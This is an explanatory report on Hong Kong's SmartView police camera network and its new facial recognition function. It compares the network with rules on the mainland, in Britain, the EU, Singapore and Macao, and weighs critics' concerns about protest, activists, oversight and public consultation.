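The Chinese government has the world's largest network of surveillance cameras, according to AP's *From beaches to ski slopes, photos show how cameras keep watch*. It grew out of several overlapping projects, including Skynet, which put cameras in cities from the mid-2000s. Sharp Eyes, which began in 2015, focused more on the countryside, and the government wanted it to help cover every "key public space" by the end of 2020, according to the online magazine ChinaFile. Sharp Eyes also encouraged residents to watch public cameras on their televisions and phones and report anything suspicious, according to China Digital Times' *Sharper Eyes*. The Hong Kong police have not announced anything like this.

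Even on the mainland, what an officer can search varies from place to place, because these projects do not form one system. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* reports that central and local bodies ran them in waves that reached only some parts of the country. The central government distributed 3.1 billion renminbi to Sharp Eyes projects by the end of 2017, and its plan for 2016 to 2020 expected 250 model cities to allocate 10 billion.

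Mainland police search for faces in both recordings and live footage. In 2018, for example, they arrested several wanted men at concerts by the Hong Kong singer Jacky Cheung after facial recognition identified them in the crowd. Some Chinese companies have also helped the authorities single out Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, according to a *New York Times* investigation. There is no report of the Hong Kong police searching for people by ethnicity.

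China introduced two sets of national rules in 2025. One, a regulation on public cameras, took effect in April. It bans cameras in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms and requires operators to keep footage for at least 30 days. Hong Kong police treat 31 days as the normal maximum.

The mainland's facial recognition rules followed in June. Companies that rely on consent must ask for it separately, assess the effect on privacy and normally offer another way to prove identity. An organisation that stores the facial data of 100,000 people must register with the authorities. In public places, facial recognition equipment must be necessary for public security and marked by a conspicuous sign. The sign requirement is stricter than Hong Kong's practice for linked cameras, where the owner decides whether to put up a SmartView notice.

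These rules restrict a gym or a landlord much more than the police, who do not need consent to carry out their legal duties and can usually argue that a camera serves public security. The ministry in charge of the police issued the facial recognition rules jointly with the internet regulator. No body independent of the government supervises police searches, so the public has little way to learn whether officers follow even the limits that apply to them.

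### Is SmartView part of Sharp Eyes?

There is no public evidence that SmartView is part of Beijing's Sharp Eyes project. The claim that it is comes mainly from a 2025 Biometric Update article, *Hong Kong Police are integrating CCTV with Beijing’s Sharp Eyes project*, about plans to link cameras belonging to the railway and three government departments. The site repeated the claim in October 2025.

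The article almost certainly confused two names that look alike only in English. The Chinese version of the funding paper calls SmartView 銳眼, literally "sharp eyes". The mainland project is 雪亮工程, or "bright as snow project", after a Communist Party slogan about the people's eyes being as bright as snow. English-language writers usually translate it as "Sharp Eyes". An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Hong Kong Police Expand AI Surveillance with Facial and License Plate Recognition* (2025) also called Hong Kong's system "Sharp Eye".

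Other details support this explanation. The Standard's *Police mulls expansion of SmartView surveillance to MTR system* called the same plan an expansion of SmartView. Biometric Update also credited Sharp Eyes with helping to solve 292 cases in Hong Kong by April 2025, which falls between the police's SmartView counts of 97 in December 2024 and 351 in July 2025. Biometric Update described no technical connection to the mainland and said it was unclear how Sharp Eyes worked in Hong Kong.

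A specification from the Shanghai police, *上海市公安局信息化项目用户需求*, gives an idea of what a real connection would involve. The force gathers video from its district branches and shares it with the city's Sharp Eyes platform, where other departments can watch it. It also planned to connect its own system to the Ministry of Public Security's system in Beijing.

There is no known comparable document for SmartView. In the Hong Kong Legislative Council funding paper, the police described links only to cameras in the city. This is weak evidence against a mainland connection, because they also left out the supplier and did not mention facial recognition by name.

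If the supplier turned out to be a mainland company, that would not prove a connection either. Engineers who maintain a system may have access to its data. That is a security risk, but it is different from giving mainland police a way to search the cameras.

Hong Kong Free Press (September 2019) reported on a private line between Hong Kong police headquarters and a mainland court. James To, then a lawmaker, called it "definitely not normal" and said the police should use the official channel, the central government's Liaison Office. The line did not concern cameras, so it is not evidence about SmartView, but it is a reason to ask the police directly about such connections.

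The authorities planned to test facial recognition in late 2024 on Chung Ying Street, which lies on the border with Shenzhen, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong gets more cameras sparking fears of repression*. The location does not establish a link either, because cameras there could operate without sending images across the border.

Mainland and Hong Kong police could share data without a permanent connection. A mainland officer could send a photograph to the Hong Kong police, who could search for the face and reply with a time and place. Hong Kong law allows some exchanges with other forces. Few people would object if the wanted person were a murderer, but they might object strongly if the person had criticised the government.

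There is no report that the police have shared SmartView data with the mainland, but the safeguards they have announced do not rule it out. In the statement Zhao reported, the police did not say what officers may do with search results, or whether they may search for someone at the request of a force outside Hong Kong. The police could answer both questions without revealing anything about how the software works.

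### The United Kingdom

In a live operation, British police compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people, which can have more than 10,000 names. They normally put up signs and finish within hours. Under the police guidelines described by the South China Morning Post, they must immediately and automatically delete the biometric data of anyone who does not match.

This deletion rule is the clearest difference from Hong Kong, where the data that police keep for up to 180 days may include strangers.

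British police normally need a superintendent's approval for a live facial recognition operation, and a single approval covers everyone on the watchlist. In Hong Kong, an inspector can approve a search but has to approve each use. This should make it easier to ask why the police want to find a particular person, so the British rule is not necessarily stricter, even though it requires a higher-ranking officer.

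The comparison with Britain is weakest for retrospective searches, which look for faces in stored images. British police usually use these searches to find a possible name for an unknown suspect, by comparing the suspect's image with photographs of people they have arrested. A SmartView search of recorded footage can produce a record of someone's movements, including a visit to a clinic or a political meeting.

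Britain's most important court case on the subject began in Cardiff. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to South Wales Police using live facial recognition near him while he was out shopping and later at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, for three main reasons:

- The rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras.
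- The force had not properly assessed the effect on people's privacy and other rights.
- The force had not done enough to check whether the software worked less well for women or for some ethnic groups.

The court found the effect of facial recognition on Bridges's privacy proportionate to the benefits, partly because the system deleted his data almost at once. Police forces could therefore keep using the technology under clearer rules, and in April 2026 the Metropolitan Police won a case about its own policy.

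The ruling's reasoning would be useful to anyone challenging SmartView in Hong Kong, although it does not bind judges there. South Wales Police lost even though it had published its policies, because they were too vague, whereas SmartView's detailed rules are internal. The force also could not properly check its software for bias, because the manufacturer kept some details secret. The court found the company's secrecy understandable but did not accept it as an excuse for the police. Chow's argument about criminals is a better reason for secrecy, but it would not excuse the police from testing the software themselves.

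The British government now wants a law specifically for this technology. It published its plans in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) on 4 November 2026, the day before the Hong Kong police briefing. The plans include new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A Police Reform Bill would put the rules into law for England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

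How much this will restrict the police depends on details Parliament has yet to settle. In June, digital rights groups wrote to the Home Office with what they considered the minimum protections, Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who already oversees police use of both technologies, published his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) the day after SmartView's facial recognition went live. He supported the framework but wanted lawmakers to define the safeguards, EconoTimes reported.

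Until the law passes, British police will keep relying on their general powers, data protection and human rights law, and guidelines. Like Hong Kong, Britain started using facial recognition before passing a law on it. But British police have published results from their live operations, including false alerts, and judges have examined two forces' rules in detail.

### The European Union

Germany is on the Hong Kong police's list of places with public cameras. Like the rest of the European Union, it is subject to the AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and human trafficking. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, and they may use it to look for suspects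 in certain serious crimes, including murder, rape and armed robbery.

The exceptions apply only in countries that pass their own law to allow them. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they have to stop and delete the data.

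Under such a law, European police could probably have searched for the missing person in their eighties, the case Hong Kong's police use as their main example. The emergency rule would have let them begin at once. They could not normally use live facial recognition to find a pickpocket or a burglar. Thefts and burglaries made up more than half of the first 351 cases SmartView assisted in, so the European rules would prohibit live searches in much of its everyday work.

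Police in Frankfurt, for example, take the narrower approach. In 2025 they began using live facial recognition around the main railway station to look for people such as missing children and terrorism suspects, and they need a court order.

The AI Act is less strict about recorded footage. It lets police search recordings for a suspect in any specific criminal case, though they generally need permission from a court or another authority within 48 hours. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. National laws and the EU's data protection rules for police apply in the meantime.

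The act also does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. A European intelligence service could therefore use facial recognition without following the act, though other laws would still apply. This exemption would not cover SmartView as a whole, because the police also use it against ordinary crime.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament extended police facial recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned assembly, shortly before the annual Pride march in Budapest. Legal experts argued that this broke EU law. Critics of Hong Kong's system worry about a similar use, but Hungarians, unlike people in Hong Kong, could cite a specific ban that applied to their police.

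### Singapore and Macao

The South China Morning Post reported that Singapore's police planned to expand their network from more than 90,000 cameras to 200,000 by 2030 and to delete footage after 31 days unless they needed it for an investigation. The larger network would have about 286 cameras per square kilometre, more than five times Hong Kong's density in 2028.

Siu said many Singaporeans wanted cameras where they lived. He had heard this from a Singaporean police officer, so it is weak evidence. Cameras in stairwells and car parks may well be popular, but his claim is even weaker evidence that residents would accept searches for their faces. It is unclear how often Singapore's police use their street cameras for such searches.

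Singapore's main data protection law does not apply to public agencies, including the police. They follow separate government rules, and no independent privacy regulator oversees them. On paper, Hong Kong has stronger protection, because its privacy law covers the police and its privacy commissioner can investigate them.

Macao is smaller, but its political position is more similar to Hong Kong's because it is also a Chinese city with its own laws and police. It has had a law specifically on police cameras in public places since 2012. When its police began testing facial recognition on some of those cameras around 2020, they said they would use it on recordings and not to follow people live. Hong Kong's police went further by introducing facial recognition for recordings and live video at the same time, without a law specifically on police cameras.

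| Place | Police use of facial recognition | Main legal basis | Approval and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Recordings and live cameras | General police powers and privacy law | Inspector approves; Privacy Commissioner can investigate, with exceptions |
| Mainland China | Recordings and live cameras | Police powers and national rules from 2025 | Mostly the police and government |
| England and Wales | Live operations with lists; searches of stored photographs | General police powers, privacy and human rights law; new law planned | Senior officer approves live use; courts and regulators; new watchdog planned |
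| European Union | Live use for three purposes; wider use on recordings | AI Act, national laws and data protection law | Judge or independent authority for live use |
| Singapore | Extent of use on street cameras unclear | Police powers and government data rules | No independent privacy regulator |

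## What do critics object to, and how do the authorities answer?

Academics raised the main objections to facial recognition on SmartView in 2024 and 2025, after the authorities had announced it but before it started. Some of the fear behind these objections dates from the 2019 protests.

### The lampposts of 2019

In the summer of 2019 the Hong Kong government put up the first of a planned 400 "smart" lampposts with cameras and sensors. It said they collected data on traffic, weather and air quality and could not recognise faces. Many protesters did not believe this. On 24 August, during a march in Kwun Tong, some of them cut through lampposts with an electric saw and pulled them down with ropes. They damaged about 20.

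No evidence emerged that the lampposts recognised faces, but it was reasonable to suspect that the police had the technology. In October 2019 Bloomberg reported that the police had had access for at least three years to software that could match faces in video. The following year lawmakers asked whether any government cameras used facial recognition. John Lee, then security chief and now chief executive, did not answer, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong to install 2000 more CCTV cameras in 2024* (2024).

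Protesters had good reason to fear being identified. By 2023 the authorities had prosecuted nearly 3,000 of the more than 10,000 people police had arrested, and prosecutors in the riot trials often relied on video. Masks and identical black clothes made many people in that video hard to tell apart. With today's network, officers could look for the moment someone took off their mask, then search for that face on the railway and in housing estates.

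Zhao reported that SmartView cameras are now mounted on smart lampposts, among other places. The protesters were wrong about the lampposts in 2019, but a camera on one of them can now be part of a network that searches for faces.

### Will the police use it against activists?

Steve Tsang, director of the SOAS China Institute at the University of London, told CNN in October 2024 that the new cameras could be "used for political repression" if the police used them under the national security law. He expected the cameras to bring Hong Kong's policing closer to the mainland's unless the authorities promised not to use them that way, according to the CNN report carried by the American television station KRDO.

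At the time, the police replied that they would follow the law and their internal guidelines. Two years later, they list national security first among SmartView's purposes. They have therefore not made the promise Tsang asked for, and it is hard to see how they could while the network has that purpose.

The authorities' best defence is that they will use facial recognition only to investigate crimes and find missing people. How much this protects activists depends on what counts as a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong Beijing Tightens Social Control* (2026) reported that people can go to prison for peaceful online comments in favour of independence, or for selling books about opposition figures. According to the group, in June 2026 the government also gave the chief executive the power to designate any criminal act a national security case, which means the defendant can lose the right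 to bail. Since March the police have been able to demand the passwords to a national security suspect's devices, so finding someone on camera could also lead officers to that person's messages and friends.

Beijing says these laws target only a small minority, a claim the group calls dishonest. The arrest figures partly support Beijing's claim. By June 2026, the police had arrested 401 people for endangering national security, or about one in every 19,000 residents, and the courts had convicted 182. But a search for one activist can show whom that person meets, so people who have never been arrested may avoid the activist.

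There is no known case of the police using SmartView to find someone over a political offence. But such a case might not become public, because Human Rights Watch reported that the police increasingly keep national security arrests secret. The police could answer the objection much better by publishing how many face searches they run each year in national security cases, which would not identify anyone.

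### Can people still attend a gathering unnoticed?

The police describe facial recognition as a way to find particular suspects, so an officer should have no reason to search for the faces of people at a lawful gathering. Chow's remark that the system safeguards good citizens implies that they have nothing to fear.

However, a peaceful gathering can still be unlawful. Organisers have to notify the police of larger marches and meetings, and the police can ban them. Taking part in a banned march is punishable by up to five years in prison. In 2021 a court convicted the publisher Jimmy Lai, the veteran democrat Martin Lee and others over a peaceful march in August 2019. An officer could search for the faces of people on such a march without breaking the promise to use the function only against crime.

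The same problem affects smaller acts. After police beat passengers on a train at Prince Edward station on 31 August 2019, people came to lay flowers there. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong Silences Remembrance of Police Abuses* (2026) reports that doing so can now lead to prison. The station is in the Mong Kok area, where the police installed the first SmartView cameras. If officers treated the flowers as a crime, they could take a picture of an unknown mourner and search for the same face on cameras along the mourner's route home.

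The authorities already wanted to identify marchers before SmartView existed. In March 2023 they allowed one of the first protests in years, a march against a land reclamation project. They limited it to 100 people and required everyone to wear a numbered tag.

A public rule could meet much of this objection, but none is known. For example, the police could promise to search footage of demonstrations for faces only after serious violence, and to immediately delete the templates of everyone else there.

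### Does surveillance keep people away?

Some evidence from other places suggests that police facial recognition discourages people from attending events. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, published a survey of just over 1,000 Londoners in its *Final Report on Live Facial Recognition*. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where police used the technology. This is the most relevant figure because it concerns facial recognition at events, but people often don't act as they say they would in surveys.

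For *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when mass surveillance by American intelligence was revealed. Views fell from about 3 million a month to about 2.2 million within two months, while popular articles on other subjects showed no similar drop. Reading these articles was legal, so the drop suggests that fear of surveillance can discourage lawful behaviour. The study doesn't show how people respond to street cameras.

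The study closest to Hong Kong's circumstances is *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of mainland China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They compared nearly three million government purchasing contracts with records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest, and found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. Fine weather normally brings more people out to protest, but the researchers found that it increased unrest less in places that had bought more of the technology.

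That comparison is clever because local governments do not control the weather, but it can't separate people who stayed home out of fear from people the police stopped in advance. Some of the incidents were also violent. The finding still makes it hard to dismiss critics' worry about protest as paranoia.

It would be difficult to repeat such a study in Hong Kong. Mass protest ended there in 2020 with the pandemic restrictions and the national security law, four years before the first SmartView camera, so the cameras cannot have caused its end. They could make it harder for protest to return, because people who might otherwise join a crowd of strangers may stay away if they could be traced afterwards.

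### Will the uses keep widening?

In October 2026 周 observed that SmartView was expanding from police cameras to commercial malls, and from recordings to live recognition. 周 thought it was becoming clear that Hong Kong was moving towards a real-time network for tracking faces, but cautioned that it would be too simple to say the city already had one.

The record supports this, since in under three years the police have added number plates, faces and a national security purpose to a programme that started with 15 sets of cameras and, by their own account, no tracking functions. They may add more. Chow said on the eve of the launch that the police planned 200 drone stations across the city for a network of "air patrols", 星島日報 reported. It is unclear whether the police will search the drones' pictures for faces.

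In the authorities' defence, they never kept the plan for facial recognition secret. The Standard's *Police to set up 2000 security cameras across the city* reports that Raymond Siu, then the police commissioner, said before the first cameras went up that some might include it. Chow also kept his promise to tell the public before facial recognition started. Extending a system that has helped solve murders is not an abuse in itself.

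But the public cannot tell from each announcement where the expansion will end. Officials have described the next step as natural or necessary, and Chow has called even 60,000 cameras an initial stage. The objection is also about how people judge gradual change. Someone who accepted cameras at crime black spots in 2024 might have refused a network that can search for any face in malls, stations and housing estates, but nobody asked the public about the whole system at the start.

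This objection has the strongest evidence, because much of what it predicts has already happened. A law listing the permitted uses could address it, since the police would then need lawmakers' consent to add another. This safeguard would be weaker in Hong Kong than in most places because the legislature rarely refuses the government, but it would at least make each change public and put it to a vote.

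### Can the police supervise themselves?

In October 2025 Eric Lai of the Georgetown Center for Asian Law questioned whether Hong Kong's existing rules could prevent police abuse of AI surveillance. He also doubted that the authorities paid enough attention to human rights when buying such technology (AFP in Jamaica Observer, 2025). The police have since decided to choose a supplier without an open tender, which makes his second doubt more pressing. Several experts told CNN in 2024 that the existing laws, which are decades old and have broad exemptions for the police, might not be enough.

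The police answer by pointing to their internal controls, such as a supervisor's approval and a log of each use. These can stop or catch an officer who breaks the rules, but they don't prevent a search that the force itself wants.

Supervision from higher up also involves few outsiders. Chow's superiors, Tang and Lee, are both former police officers. Human Rights Watch reported that at least six other heads or deputy heads of departments come from law enforcement. These officials know better than most people what to look for, but they are also likely to share the force's view of which risks matter.

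Normann Witzleb, who teaches data protection law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, was more cautious than Tsang and Lai. He said in 2024 that the authorities had not yet explained in detail how they would use facial recognition, according to Biometric Update. Other experts thought it might be too early to judge the effects. The police have since answered part of this criticism by naming the main uses, the rank of the officers who approve them and the time limits for data, but the guidelines that define those uses are still internal.

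Officials have argued before, as Chow does, that disclosure would help criminals, and they have taken the argument too far. In 2020 Lee called it "not appropriate" to disclose even the number of government cameras, Hong Kong Free Press reported. The police now publish the size of SmartView and advertise its growth, with no sign that this has helped criminals.

### Did anyone ask the public?

In March 2024, Hartley (2024), a public policy scholar then at City University of Hong Kong, argued that technology cannot succeed without public trust, and that governments earn trust by consulting the public, being open and keeping promises. Hartley did not oppose cameras as such. His study of smart city programmes in Hong Kong had found that support depends partly on how well the government explains its plans for the technology.

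Warner Cheuk, the deputy chief secretary, said in early 2024 that he understood some people's privacy concerns, but his only answer was the familiar one that other places have more cameras.

In a February 2026 paper, the government did ask members of the Legislative Council for their views on the expansion and their support for the funding. But consulting lawmakers in Hong Kong is a poor substitute for consulting the public, because voters directly elect only 20 of the 90 members. The government also never named facial recognition in the paper.

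According to The Standard, Chow promised to announce the function in advance so that the police and the community could adapt. This treats public acceptance as something to prepare for after the decision, and the November briefing came too late for any comments to change much.

British police also started using the technology before any public consultation, but Britain consulted the public before drafting a law. Hong Kong has announced neither a consultation nor a law.

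### Who can still criticise the system?

Public silence is weak evidence of consent in Hong Kong, because many groups that would have led a campaign against the cameras no longer exist there. Apple Daily, the largest pro-democracy newspaper, closed in 2021, and Amnesty International shut its Hong Kong offices the same year. The League of Social Democrats, which often organised street protests, disbanded in June 2025. The Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to dissolve that December.

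People who speak out on their own also face risks. After the fire at Wang Fuk Court in November 2025, the authorities arrested a student and a YouTuber for sedition when they criticised the government, according to Human Rights Watch. The fire was unrelated to SmartView, but anyone considering a petition against the cameras would probably remember those arrests.

Even mild criticism can come with legal precautions. Hong Kong Free Press published Hartley's article with a standard note that its opinion pieces suggest changes "without an intention of hatred, discontent or hostility" towards the authorities. The note's wording resembles that of the sedition offence.

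Some criticism still appears. When the police presented facial recognition, the Hong Kong business magazine 經濟一週 wrote that they had not disclosed the details of privacy protection, the limits on data use or the oversight system, according to the Chinese version of the anoni.net digest. Lai made a similar complaint but also referred to abuse of power. The sharpest critics mostly speak from abroad, and readers in Hong Kong may not hear them. AFP's report on the launch, carried by Noovo Info, quoted Chow and Tang but no critic of the system.

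Foreign governments have also criticised the security laws and the officials who enforce them. The United States imposed sanctions on Tang in 2020 and on Siu in 2025, accusing them of undermining the city's autonomy or freedoms. Those sanctions, which were unrelated to SmartView, give the police another reason to hide the supplier's name.

### Do people in Hong Kong support it?

Many people probably support the system. Crime worries people who have no interest in politics, and families of people with dementia have reason to welcome a faster search for a missing relative. In 2024 the lawmaker 陳克勤 called on the authorities to speed up the use of technology in policing, and LegCo's security panel backed the expansion. Supporters can also point to September 2026, when, according to Chow, Hong Kong had no robberies. At the 2025 rate of about five or six a month, chance alone would produce such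 a month only about once in 20 years. Something had probably improved, but facial recognition can't have been the cause because it had not started.

Chow's claim that people accept cameras much more than they did two or three decades ago is also plausible, since phones and dashboard cameras have made filming ordinary. But his comparison leaves out 2019, when protesters sawed down lampposts, and press reports of his remarks mention no poll.

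Independent polling has become harder. In February 2025 the Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute, the city's best-known independent pollster, suspended its self-funded surveys, a month after national security police searched its office. An official consultation might not reveal much either, because people who disagree with a security measure may well prefer not to say so under their own names. When the government consulted on the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance in early 2024, it reported that almost 99% of about 13,000 submissions were supportive.

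In the London survey, 57% of people thought police use of live facial recognition was acceptable, and 83% did when the aim was to find serious offenders. An anonymous poll in Hong Kong could likewise measure support for using the technology to find each of the following: a lost grandparent, an armed robber, a shoplifter and someone who wrote a slogan on a wall. It could also measure support for letting the police keep facial data on people they were not looking for.
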